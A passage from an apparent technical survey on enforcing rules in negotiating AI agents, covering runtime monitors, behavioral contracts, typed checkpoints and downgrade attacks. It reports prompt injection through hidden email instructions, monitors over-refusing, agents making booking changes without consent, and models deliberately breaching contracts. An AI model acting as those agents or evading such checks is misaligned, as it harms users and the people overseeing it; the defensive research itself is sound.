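The prompt and the second model prevented most violations, but mainly by refusing too much. The difference grew with a weaker model. With the rules in its prompt, that model avoided only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent because its verdicts don't depend on the model. However, the agent completed 68 percent of permitted tasks instead of 90.

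These results favor monitors, but two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software. A monitor can also enforce only the rules somebody has written. When the team replayed 5,435 recorded runs that had broken the written procedures, ContrAgent caught 75.1 percent. Correcting its most important reading of the tool results raised this only to 75.4 percent, so nearly all the misses came from gaps in the contracts. Agents that have just met and negotiated an interface will probably leave more gaps in their contracts than people who worked from a finished rulebook.

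The tool-call approach similarly misses harmful text. The researchers also replayed attacks in which an email or web page contains hidden instructions for the agent. Without any component to recognize these instructions, ContrAgent reduced successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. In 82 percent of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent, and others caused harm through its written reply. The monitor would also miss a hotel's agent promising a sea view the hotel doesn't have.

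Checking the order of steps can still reveal failures that the final result doesn't show. In another test, Claude 3.7 reached the right result four times in a row on 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the field, but never without breaking a rule in at least one run. Almost all of its successful runs broke the same minor rule, against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. When Xiao and colleagues ignored that rule, the model reached the right result four times in a row without breaking any other rule on 19 to 59 percent of tasks.

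### A probability in place of a guarantee

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) assumes that models are unreliable and defines what it means to keep a contract most of the time. A contract has preconditions, rules about the agent's state and actions, and recovery steps for when the agent breaks a rule. The agent must never break hard rules, such as a spending limit, but may briefly break soft ones, such as keeping a professional tone.

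Let $C_{\text{hard}}(t)$ and $C_{\text{soft}}(t)$ be the shares of hard and soft rules that hold at step $t$ of a session of length $T$. An agent $(p, \delta, k)$-satisfies the contract if, whenever the preconditions hold at the start,

$$\Pr\big[\,C_{\text{hard}}(t) = 1 \text{ for all } t \le T\,\big] \ge p,$$

$$\Pr\big[\,\text{whenever } C_{\text{soft}}(t) < 1-\delta,\; C_{\text{soft}}(t') \ge 1-\delta \text{ for some } t' \le \min(t+k,\,T),\; t' \ge t\,\big] \ge p.$$

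With $p = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $k = 3$, the agent breaks no hard rule in at least 99 percent of sessions. In at least 99 percent of sessions, it also recovers within three steps whenever more than a tenth of the soft rules fail.

Recovery makes a large difference over a long session. An agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99 gets through 100 steps without a violation only $0.99^{100} \approx 37$ percent of the time. If it recovers from 95 percent of violations, Bhardwaj's bound for a session in which it recovers from all of them is

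$$1 - 100 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.95.$$

Bhardwaj describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but only the bound is linear. If the events are independent, as the lemma assumes, the probability is $0.9995^{100} \approx 0.951$, which still declines exponentially, though more slowly. The 37 and 95 percent figures also measure different things, since a recovered violation has still happened. An agent can apologize for a rude message, but it may not be able to get a payment back.

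Bhardwaj also models drift, the tendency of an agent to depart from its instructions during a long session. A drift score $D$ between 0 and 1 combines the share of broken rules with a measure of how far the agent's recent actions differ from those in a compliant session. Bhardwaj assumes that it changes according to

$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which the agent drifts by itself, $\gamma$ is the strength of the correction, and the last term is random noise. Over time, $D$ settles into a normal distribution with mean $\alpha/\gamma$ and variance $\sigma^2/2\gamma$. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives the corresponding limit on large deviations:

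$$\Pr\left[D > \frac{\alpha}{\gamma} + \eta\right] \le e^{-\gamma\eta^2/\sigma^2} \qquad (\eta > 0).$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the drift averages 0.2, and the chance of finding it above 0.3 is at most about 8 percent.

The mathematics is standard, but the bound holds only if the three parameters stay constant, the correction grows in proportion to the drift, and the noise is Gaussian, which messages from a hostile hotel are not. The theorem also states that average drift stays below 1 if $\gamma > \alpha$, but this guarantees little because the score can't exceed 1 by definition. More seriously, the score is an average. If a contract has 20 equally weighted rules and broken rules count for 60 percent of the score, an unauthorized payment that breaks one rule adds only 0.03.

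Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions with seven models from six companies. Agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This establishes that the monitor works, but not that the agents behaved better, because a system with no monitor can detect little. Compliance with hard rules was between 88 and 100 percent, so enforcement didn't prevent every violation. Average drift stayed below 0.27. The strongest models recovered from every violation, but others recovered from as few as 17 percent. Each check took less than 10 milliseconds.

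A probabilistic bound describes a population of runs, so it depends on which runs occur and how often, whereas a behavioral guarantee holds for each run, whatever the other party sends. With $p = 0.99$, an agent that makes 10,000 bookings may break a hard rule in 100 of them.

Someone also has to estimate $p$ from data. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that distinguishing 95 percent reliability from 85 percent takes roughly 58 sessions. They warn that the resulting certificate doesn't carry over to a different mix of tasks or a newer model. Two agents that have just negotiated their protocol have no past sessions using it from which to estimate $p$, and either company may replace its model next month.

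The mix of tasks matters most when the other party can influence it. Sikaroudi's airline agent sometimes changed a booking without the required "yes", but only when customers told it to stop asking. An estimate of its compliance rate based on cooperative customers would have been close to 100 percent, and accurate for those customers. But a hotel that learns which replies make a traveler's agent skip a step can send those replies every time.

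## Typed checkpoints inside a free conversation

A monitor for a free conversation has to interpret every message, and it will get some wrong. Typed checkpoints remove most of this need for interpretation. At a typed checkpoint, ordinary software refuses to carry out a certain action, such as charging a card, until it has received and checked a structured record. The agents can otherwise talk as they like. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agreements between manufacturers, suppliers and carriers. Obligations begin only when every company has confirmed the same version of the terms, identified by its hash, so an "accept" in conversation creates no obligation.

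### Two checkpoints for a hotel booking

A traveler in San Francisco and a hotel in Paris could start with two records. Their agents discuss rooms and breakfast in English, and perhaps haggle over the price. When the hotel's agent is ready to make an offer, it fills in a quote:

```
{
  "id": "q-7f31c0",
  "check_in": "2027-03-12",
  "check_out": "2027-03-15",
  "time_zone": "Europe/Paris",
  "room": "double",
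  "total": 54000,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "expiry": "2027-03-05T18:00:00+01:00"
}
```

The total is in cents, so the stay costs 540 euros. The hotel's software checks that every field is present and valid, then signs the record. To accept, the traveler's agent sends a second signed record that contains the quote's hash. Let $q$ be the quote, $a$ the acceptance, $h$ the hash function, $x$ the amount to charge in the quote's currency, and $t$ the time when the acceptance reaches the hotel. The payment software charges the card only if both signatures are valid, nobody has used the acceptance before, and

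$$a.\text{quote} = h(q) \;\wedge\; x = q.\text{total} \;\wedge\; t \le q.\text{expiry}.$$

Suppose the hotel's agent now writes that the price has gone up to 620 euros, and the traveler's agent answers "fine". Nothing happens until the hotel issues a new quote and the traveler's agent accepts it, because the old acceptance cites a different hash.

The records settle several of the misunderstandings that free language allowed, but each leaves a further question open.

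| Question in the conversation | What the records settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price per night or for the stay? | The total is 540 euros | Whether the hotel will also collect a local tax on arrival |
| When does "until Friday" end? | At 18:00 in Paris, which is 9:00 in San Francisco | Whether the hotel keeps the room free until then or only the price |
| Does "please hold the room" accept the quote? | No, because only an acceptance record does | Whether the traveler wanted this room at all |
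| Which offer did the traveler accept? | The one with the matching hash | Whether "double" means one large bed or two |

Standards for online purchases already work much like this. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to sign the final checkout and the buyer's authorization to contain its hash. It treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code must do all the checking, and no language model may run the screen where a person approves a purchase. If the person won't be present, they sign limits in advance, and software checks the purchase against those limits.

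UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) adapts this scheme to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through agents. The protocol's checkout record has a currency, totals and an expiry time, which is six hours after creation unless the merchant sets another. Two programs can order the fields of the same JSON data differently, which would change the hash, so UCP prescribes one standard form. Before completing a sale, the merchant's software confirms that the terms the buyer signed match the merchant's current terms.

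Southern (2026) reported in September, in *Google Plans To Adopt UCP Draft Spec For AI Mode Hotel Booking*, that UCP had published a draft for hotel bookings. If the draft is widely adopted, ordinary bookings would use records that people wrote in advance, and agents would need to negotiate records only for deals that no standard covers.

### Offering only the permitted tools

A checkpoint is useful only if the language model can't act without passing it. Concordat, the Python library that Sikaroudi tested on airline bookings, ensures this by changing which tools the model can see. A developer marks each tool with the state in which the agent may use it and the states to which it can lead. From these marks, Concordat derives a protocol

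$$P = (S, A, s_0, F, \delta), \qquad \delta : S \times A \to 2^S,$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $s_0$ the starting state and $F$ the set of final states. $\delta(s,a)$ is the set of states to which action $a$ can lead from state $s$. On each turn, Concordat gives the model only the tools for which $\delta$ is defined in the current state. It also rejects any protocol with a state from which no final state can be reached, so a legal way to finish always exists. (The agent may still not take it.)

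Sikaroudi's example is a refund agent that must verify a customer's identity before it can propose a refund. Only a person can approve the proposal. Concordat keeps the tool for proposing refunds off the model's list until the identity check succeeds, and if the model calls it anyway, Concordat returns an error before the tool runs. In the first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that produced it was no longer on the list. The prompt now includes a note that Concordat offers tools step by step.

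Developers often build a new agent by extending an old one, and an added tool could bypass the checkpoint. Concordat therefore compares the two agents' protocols. It removes the steps the old agent doesn't have from each of the new agent's runs, then checks that the old agent could perform the remaining steps and pass through the same states. Suppose a developer adds a tool called `instant_refund` that leads straight to the state "refunded". Removing that step leaves an empty run, but the old agent can reach "refunded" only through verification, a proposal and approval, so Concordat rejects the new agent before it runs.

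There may be infinitely many runs, but the algorithm needs to examine only pairs of a state of the new agent and a set of states the old agent could be in. If both have the same five states, there are at most $5 \cdot 2^5 = 160$ pairs. The comparison covers only the order of steps, not the code behind them, so a new agent whose identity check always succeeds would pass.

For the airline test, Sikaroudi used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customers. The Concordat agent had two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". It could look things up in both but change bookings only in "confirmed". A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the agent to "confirmed", and any other customer message moved it back to "chatting". The simulated customers said yes only if the agent asked a second time.

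| Model | Agent | Tasks completed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

Neither difference in completed tasks is significant, but the samples are too small to rule out a real drop with Concordat. With Haiku, a rough 95 percent interval runs from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 12. Part of the standard agent's lead also came from breaking the rule. In 11 of the 13 Haiku runs that it alone completed, it simply made the change, while the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person. Sikaroudi then instructed the Concordat agent to restate the change and ask again. With gpt-4.1, it transferred 7 customers and the standard agent transferred 11, but the model had changed as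 well as the instructions.

The benchmark missed most of the violations because it checks only the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer. In the first Haiku run with difficult customers, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks and still earned full reward in 8 of them. Some violations did damage. One customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights replied "just do it and stop asking", and the gpt-4.1 agent created a new booking that nobody had requested.

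The Concordat agent's zeros in the table were guaranteed, because the checkpoint and the measurement use the same keyword test. The standard agent's failures are better evidence. Sikaroudi read the customer messages that preceded 49 of the unconfirmed changes, and only two, which said "go ahead", could reasonably count as consent.

The keyword test accepts "yes, but not that one", and it doesn't tie a "yes" to a particular change. After a "yes", the agent can use any tool that alters bookings, with any details, until the customer writes again. An acceptance that cites a hash would prevent this. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real deployments.

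### Checking outputs, plans and generated code

*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets developers choose which parts of a workflow stay in prose and which become checked data. A value from a model starts as "proposed". It becomes "validated" once software has checked its form, and "committed" once it meets a condition set by the developer, such as a person's approval. If a committed value changes, XFlow marks everything computed from it as out of date. For example, changing the dates of a hotel stay would make the old total out of date.

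On a newer version of τ-bench, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 99.1 percent of telecom tasks but followed the rules in only 63.7 percent. With XFlow, both figures were 100 percent. XFlow raised the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's compliance on the same tasks only from 77.2 to 82.5 percent, so the checks evidently didn't cover every rule. In retail, both models followed the rules more often with XFlow, but their completion rates fell by about 2 percentage points.

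One recorded conversation shows how hard consent is to define. A customer wanted to correct a passenger's name, and the agent asked whether the date of birth was still right. The customer replied, "Yes. No other changes needed. Just update the name." Li and colleagues count the change that followed as a violation because the customer had confirmed the date of birth, not the change. That reading is strict, since "just update the name" sounds like permission. Concordat's keyword test would have allowed the change. If the confirmation were a record naming the exact change, customers and agents wouldn't have to rely on either reading.

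Soteria, by He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, attaches a precondition and a postcondition to each tool. A payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid card, and promise a confirmation number in return. Before using any tools, the model writes a plan with branches in a small formal language, and the verifier Dafny checks it. Let $\Sigma(s)$ be everything known when the plan reaches step $s$, $P_a$ the precondition of tool $a$, and $g$ the condition for taking the branch that calls it. If $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the conditions of all the branches at that step, Dafny has to prove

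$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P_a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n,$$

so that no call is invalid and some branch is always open. It also checks rules about order. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels a reservation without first checking whether the passenger has already flown part of it.

Checking a plan in advance can also cover rules that require a later action, which a monitor can't enforce by blocking calls. For example, one rule in the tests required an agent to read a file back after writing it. A verifier can reject any plan that finishes successfully without reading the file back.

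The agent may still depart from its plan, so Soteria also checks every call at runtime. With GPT-5.4-mini on 50 airline tasks, verified plans alone left 12 violations, and adding the runtime check removed them all. Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria had no violations. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 percent of the airline tasks without a violation, against 56 percent with the best alternative, at more than twice the cost.

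As with Concordat, the absence of violations follows from the design, because the monitor decides what to block using the same formulas that define a violation. People spent a few hours per field checking and completing these formulas, and He and colleagues corrected some of them while auditing the results. Two agents that have just met don't have time for this checking and correction.

Programmatic Agent Control Types (Pact), a programming language presented at the PLDI conference in June 2026, comes closer to runtime negotiation because a model can create new data types, workflows and policies during a task. Pact checks each one against the surrounding program as soon as the model writes it, and a recovery mechanism repairs those that fail. For example, a traveler's agent could add a deposit field to its quote record halfway through a booking. Pact used nearly two thirds fewer output tokens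 than programs that rely on assertions and took half the time, but these figures don't measure whether the new types matched anyone's intentions.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) states the general principle behind such languages. If a language guarantees a property for every program that passes its type check, and an agent's code must pass that check before it runs, the property holds for the entire system. This only works if the whole system is written in that language, including the code that retries failed steps. A company can do this for its own agents, but not for the hotel's.

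### When each side keeps its own records

These systems protect the tools of one organization. In the Concordat experiment, an agent dealt with a customer, and the airline's database was the only record of the booking. The traveler's agent and the hotel's agent, however, keep separate records, and messages between them can arrive late. The traveler could end up without a room even though both checkpoints worked, if the hotel sold its last room a minute before a valid acceptance arrived.

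In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) work out what to add, using the example of an airline that needs hotel rooms after a flight disruption. They require a third record, in which the hotel answers the acceptance with either a confirmation or a closure, but never both. Each side must also check that the other's agent had authority to make the deal, because a signature identifies the key holder but doesn't prove that the company allowed the purchase.

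In their example, the airline accepts 120 rooms at 600 UAE dirhams each, so it may owe up to 72,000 dirhams. Let $B$ be its budget, $C$ the amount already committed, $R$ the set of accepted offers that are still waiting for an answer, and $E(o)$ the most that an offer $o$ can cost. The airline may accept only if

$$C + \sum_{r \in R} E(r) + E(o) \le B.$$

Its software must check this, reserve the money and store the acceptance in a single database transaction. If it checked first and reserved later, two agents could spend the same money. The hotel likewise allocates the rooms in the same transaction that stores its confirmation.

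The hardest case is when the deadline passes without an answer, because the hotel may have confirmed and the message may still be on its way. If the airline released the money, it could then book elsewhere and owe both hotels. It therefore keeps the money aside until it receives the hotel's confirmation or closure. AP2 has a similar rule for purchases without a person present, under which an agent may not use a second authorization of this kind until the merchant has rejected the first. The drawback is that a hotel whose software has crashed can tie up the airline's budget indefinitely.

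Eberhardt and Habiba explored every reachable state of a small model with two bookings, between 448 and 576 states depending on the configuration, and found no violation. When they let the airline release its money after a timeout, a confirmed booking lost its funding. The software that would enforce these rules is still a proposal.

Agreements also change after acceptance. In an example by Wang and colleagues, a road closure delays a delivery, and the carrier records a new date while the buyer still measures lateness from the old one. Wang and colleagues' software lists all the obligations in force, including payments that aren't due yet, and rejects any amendment that leaves one out. On cases chosen to test this, 74 percent of outcomes were correct with the check and 32 percent without it. Similarly, if a traveler moves a hotel stay by a day, the new record would have to specify what happens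 to the money already paid.

### Where to put the checkpoints

A checkpoint on the payment alone doesn't prevent other harm. The traveler's agent might send passport details to the wrong hotel, or cancel an existing reservation because it expects a better one. These actions are hard to undo, so they need checkpoints too, though a question about breakfast does not.

A rough calculation can help with cases in between. Suppose the conversation leads to a wrong action with probability $p$, the checkpoint catches a share $d$ of these errors, and each error costs $L$. The checkpoint is worth its own cost $c$ if

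$$p\,d\,L > c.$$

With an error rate of 1 percent and 540 euros at stake, a checkpoint that catches half the errors saves 2.70 euros per booking on average, which is much more than an extra message should cost. But $c$ also includes the cost of honest exchanges that fail at the checkpoint, such as those of the airline customers the Concordat agent transferred to a person.

Each checkpoint also requires the two sides to agree on a schema beforehand. If every message needed a schema, the agents would be back to a fixed interface and could no longer report anything its designers hadn't foreseen. Weaker models may also struggle with so much structure. In one test in *Beyond expert users* (2026), agents helping people choose items from a catalog had to make each turn a typed question, suggestion or explanation that referred to product features by their exact column names. The smaller models did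 much worse than when they could write freely. They often invented column names, even though their ordinary sentences had made sense.

Using only a few checkpoints makes runtime negotiation easier, because agents that draw up a document in Agora's way need to agree on only a few records. The talk in between doesn't change either side's obligations, so examining every possible run requires considering only the order of quotes, acceptances, and confirmations or closures. This is a smaller task than the one ZipperGen solves for a whole workflow, but it proves less. The agents may talk forever without reaching the next checkpoint, although the expiry time at least prevents an old quote from binding the hotel.

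There must also be no way around a checkpoint. Agora's agents go back to natural language when their code fails, and if they can still trigger a payment then, the checkpoint does not protect against it. Under UCP, once both sides have agreed to use signed authorizations, neither may return to an unprotected checkout. Eberhardt and Habiba apply the same principle to administrators' tools and to recovery after a crash.

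### What an acceptance proves

If every route to the traveler's money passes through the check, no payment can happen without a matching acceptance. This is a full behavioral guarantee that holds whatever the models write to each other, and it doesn't depend on a classifier. It also doesn't require the hotel's cooperation, since the traveler's own software can refuse to release the money. But the guarantee covers only the payment, so the hotel could still fail to provide the room.

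A valid record can also reveal more than its sender intended. Eberhardt and Habiba give the example of a request for $20 + s$ rooms, where $s$ is a secret that is either 0 or 1. Both 20 and 21 pass every check on the record's form, and the hotel learns the secret. The same happens in ordinary bargaining when the airline bases its counteroffer to one hotel on another hotel's private price.

An acceptance also does not prove that anyone understood the quote. The traveler's agent can cite the correct hash of a quote for the wrong week. Limits signed in advance would catch some of these mistakes. If the traveler has approved a stay from March 12 to 15 for at most 600 euros, software can reject a quote for other dates. But in AP2 the agent drafts these limits and the person only approves them, so the protection depends on how carefully the person reads them.

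*CARE* (2026) includes a customer-service log in which the system recorded a customer's confirmation for the wrong order. The customer had paid for desserts from one merchant, but that order was never confirmed. The system kept bringing up an older, delivered order from a different merchant, and the customer objected twice. The agent then acknowledged that the customer meant the desserts and asked for confirmation, but the card on the screen still showed the old order. The customer clicked "confirm" and wrote "Yes", probably in answer to the agent's sentence rather than the card. A hash check would not have caught the error, because the hash would have matched the card.

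## When the other agent gains by cheating

A typed checkpoint can stop the traveler's software from paying for the wrong quote, but it can't make the hotel provide the room. Earlier guarantees may also depend on three assumptions about the hotel. Its agent has to negotiate in good faith, so that the two agents don't settle for a weaker arrangement than they could have had. The hotel's agent also has to follow the protocol once the exchange begins. And any protocol document it sends has to be safe for the traveler's agent to read and turn into code. These assumptions can fail separately. A hotel might negotiate fairly and then keep the money without providing the room, or it might follow exactly a protocol that it wrote to its own advantage.

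The traveler can't inspect the hotel's code to see whether its program is honest in the sense of contract theory, so it matters how agents behave when cheating would benefit them. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested this using catering contracts with 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. They paired language models with a program that kept its side of the contract as long as the other party did. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment after all the food had arrived. Making the contracts easier to keep didn't reduce the breaches.

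The prompts told the models to maximize their own gain, and nothing in the game punished a breach, so these rates don't describe every agent. The rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent when the prompts forbade breaches or described repeated dealings, but a traveler doesn't know what the hotel's prompt contains.

### Downgrade attacks

Browsers and web servers can also negotiate without any prior contact. They encrypt their connections with a protocol called TLS, and at the start of each connection they choose which version and which combination of algorithms to use. In a downgrade attack, someone who controls the network between them interferes with the negotiation so that they choose a weaker option than they otherwise would.

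*Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska et al., 2016) gives a simple example in which an attacker gets two honest parties to use weak encryption, even though both follow the protocol correctly. One party offers a strong option and a weak one. The attacker deletes the strong option from the message, so the other party sees only the weak one and picks it. That party signs its choice but not the list it received, so the first party can't tell that anything is missing. The attacker then breaks the weak encryption.

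Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the two parties' settings, and let $\text{Nego}(c_A, c_B)$ be the option they would choose without interference. A protocol is secure against downgrades if, except with negligible probability, every completed session satisfies

$$\text{mode} = \text{Nego}(c_A, c_B),$$

whatever the attacker does to the messages.

The defense is to bind the session to the full record of the negotiation. Gupta and Rana (2026), in *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment*, show how this works for two devices that combine a quantum-resistant secret $K_{pq}$ with a conventional one, $K_{ec}$. A function called KDF turns the secrets into a session key. The unprotected and protected versions are

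$$K = \text{KDF}(K_{pq} \,\|\, K_{ec}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad K = \text{KDF}(\ell \,\|\, K_{pq} \,\|\, K_{ec} \,\|\, H(\tau)),$$

where $\|$ joins two strings, $\ell$ is a fixed label, and $H(\tau)$ is a hash of all the negotiation messages as that device saw them. If an attacker deletes the quantum-resistant option, the two devices have different records. In the protected version they therefore compute different keys, and the connection fails. In Gupta and Rana's tests, the attack always succeeded against the first version and never against the second.

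How the record is protected also matters. In TLS up to version 1.2, the two sides check it with a key derived from the encryption they have just negotiated. An attacker who can break the weak option quickly enough can also forge the check, which is how the Logjam attack succeeded. Gupta and Rana assume an attacker who can't break either algorithm. In TLS 1.3, the server signs the full record with a long-term key that doesn't depend on the negotiation.

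Even that left a gap in a draft of TLS 1.3, because an attacker could push both sides back to an older version without the new protection. Bhargavan and colleagues helped close the gap by having the server include its highest supported version in a random value that it already signs in the older versions. A client that has fallen back can then tell that the server supports a newer version.

### When the fallback is ordinary language

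Part of this defense works for agents without change. A hash of an English conversation reveals an altered word as reliably as a hash of a list of algorithms does. But Agora's hash covers only the final protocol document. If $m_1, \dots, m_n$ are the negotiation messages and $d$ is the document, the agents could instead sign

$$h = H(m_1, \dots, m_n, d)$$

with their long-term keys and include $h$ in every later message. TLS already protects a direct connection between them, so this would mainly guard against a marketplace or other intermediary that passes their messages on. If the intermediary removed the hotel's offer to use signed quotes, the two hashes would differ.

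The function $\text{Nego}$ is harder to reproduce. Two programs with ranked lists of options can compute which option they should have chosen. Agents conversing in English have no comparable method, so an observer can't distinguish a downgrade from an ordinary compromise. The agents would need a short formal list alongside the prose. For payments, it might rank signed records first, unsigned records second and free language last.

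Agora's agents fall back on natural language when their code fails, so anyone who can cause a failure, perhaps with a malformed message, can move the exchange to the mode with the fewest guarantees. An agent that falls back could borrow from the repair to TLS and begin with a signed list of the better modes it supports, so the other agent can see whether the fallback was necessary. A stricter precaution is to allow only approved modes for certain actions, as the Universal Commerce Protocol does for checkouts.

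The MCP and A2A standards handle version mismatches differently. In tests reported in *The Cost of Saying Hello* (2026), MCP clients refused a server that supported only an invented version. An A2A client accepted a card that advertised version 99.0.0 and completed its tasks without a warning. This did no harm, because A2A checks the version in each request and the server supported version 1.0. But the card alone is poor evidence of which versions the two agents could have used.

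Record binding also can't stop a party from lying about what it supports, and better engineering won't change that. Bhargavan and colleagues assume that both parties are honest and that attacks come only from the network. But a hotel that prefers vague terms can claim to support only free language, and the record will then contain a correctly signed lie. The traveler's agent can protect itself only by setting a minimum beforehand and leaving if the hotel won't meet it.

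### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash proves that both agents hold the same document, but the document may still be harmful or unfair. It might contain instructions aimed at the model that reads it, or lead that model to write code that does more than exchange messages. Restricted languages for generated code, such as DelftClaw's, limit the damage from such code but don't protect the model from instructions in the document. Even a document that is harmless to software can be bad for the traveler, for example if it treats silence as acceptance of a higher price.

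Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, compared such risks in MCP, A2A, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol. They followed a guide to risk assessment from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For each protocol, they rated 12 weaknesses, four in each of three phases: setting up, running and updating. Likelihood $L$ and impact $I$ each received 1, 2 or 3 points, and the risk was

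$$R = L \times I,$$

with 1 or 2 counting as low, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. The table gives their overall verdicts.

| Phase | MCP | A2A | Agora | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | high | medium | high | low to medium |
| Running | high | medium | high | mixed |
| Updating | high | medium to high | high | medium |

Agora did badly because agents declare their own identities, nothing requires them to protect the negotiation against changes, and documents spread unsigned. ANP did better mainly because its agents prove their identities cryptographically. In A2A, access tokens limit what an attacker can do.

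These ratings are expert judgments based on the specifications, since there were few public deployments to study. The scale gives a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score of 3, although a traveler would care much more about the first. Agora's document hash prevents an attacker from swapping one text for another, but the attacker can still publish a different document with its own valid hash, or offer an old one. For example, if the hotel's first booking document had no message for a declined card and a later one added it, an agent that still accepts the first has been downgraded, even though every hash is correct.

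Anbiaee and colleagues also tested MCP with two servers that offered a payment tool under the same name, only one of which was legitimate. A client that took the first match sent all 100 payments to whichever server came first in its list. When the two descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, 52 of 100 payments went to the wrong server. The selection rules made these results almost inevitable, so they don't indicate how often real clients make this mistake. But they do show that MCP doesn't prevent the mistake, because it doesn't require a link between a tool's name and its provider.

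### A protocol that is also a game

Security measures can make some kinds of cheating impossible. For the rest, it helps to know whether a protocol gives each side a reason to follow it. Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026), in *Pact*, present a language for working this out, developed at the Basis Research Institute. (Programmatic Agent Control Types, which shares the short name Pact, is a different language.)

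Pact extends choreographic programming, in which software derives each party's program from one description of the whole conversation, as with a global type. Pact adds the parties' choices, what they care about, and their beliefs about the world, so each protocol also describes a game. The paper's example is a book sale.

| Part of the sale | Ordinary choreography | Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the book | Not included | The world determines it, and each party has its own beliefs about it |
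| The buyer's interests | Not included | The buyer declares that quality matters |
| Request | The buyer sends a title | The same |
| Price | A fixed function computes it | The seller chooses it |
| Decision | The buyer accepts any price below a budget | The buyer chooses whether to accept |
| Exchange | Book for money | The same |

The buyer declares only that quality matters, not how much it would pay for quality, because an honest figure would help the seller. It still has a reason to declare something, because if the protocol contained no sign that the buyer valued the book, the seller could propose a protocol in which the buyer pays and gets nothing.

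Before they agree to the protocol, the agents can use a solver to predict how the game will go. The solver has each party imagine the other's reasoning, to a chosen depth. If $p$ is the price and $\hat q$ the quality that the buyer infers from it, the buyer's gain is $\hat q - p$. The seller maximizes

$$p \cdot \Pr[\text{the buyer believes the book is good}].$$

A naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of a good book. The seller anticipates this and charges a high price for bad books too. A buyer who reasons further realizes this and trusts the price less.

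This resembles George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Suppose a good copy is worth $20 to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and 60 percent of copies are good. If every seller asks the same price, the buyer should pay at most $0.6 \times 20 = 12$ dollars. An owner who values a good copy at $15 won't sell, so the good copies leave the market. In Pact's example, good copies stay on the market because the seller cares only about revenue, so it loses nothing by giving up a good book.

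The example also leaves out the most obvious way to cheat, which is for the buyer to keep the book and not pay. GPT-5.6-Sol typically broke its catering contracts this way. In the programs derived from the ordinary version, the seller sends the book and then waits for the money, but Pact's version keeps the exchange as one step and gives neither party a choice in it. A designer could add the choice not to pay, but the solver can analyze only the forms of cheating that somebody has thought to include.

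Gopinathan and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They haven't yet formalized Pact's semantics, proved that the derived games correctly represent the protocols, or added a check for whether a protocol rewards honest behavior.

### Does a negotiation have to end in a formal object?

They argue that for trustworthy coordination, "the output of negotiation must be a formal object", because agreements in natural language are ambiguous and unenforceable. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this claim with a board game. Two players cross a board and use up a colored chip for each square, but each holds mostly the color that the other needs. They can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, and can break those promises.

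On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61 percent of games without a contract. When a model turned their agreement into structured data that software enforced, the figure rose to 79 percent. When the agreement stayed in English and a model judged which moves it covered, the figure fell to 46 percent.

This seems to support Gopinathan and colleagues, but ambiguity wasn't the main cause. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish. Players with an English contract then made only half as many further deals as players with the other kind, often because they thought the contract was enough. The six models were also fairly old, and each played only against itself.

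Sajja and Zimmermann's results count against the strongest version of the claim. A model translated all of their negotiated English contracts into formal constraints, and a manual check found no errors. In a narrow field, then, agents can negotiate in prose and formalize the result afterward. Their results also show that precision isn't enough, because the models broke contracts that had exact prices, quantities and dates but no enforcement. Software needs a formal object to prove anything about an agreement before it begins. People often make enforceable agreements in prose, but they rely on courts to interpret them.

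### Bargaining under a checked protocol

Software can also check the bargaining itself. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, extended A2A's messages with rules for offers. If a message breaks a rule, their checking layer returns it to the sender for repair. The layer also flags messages that are legal but suspicious, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the last one.

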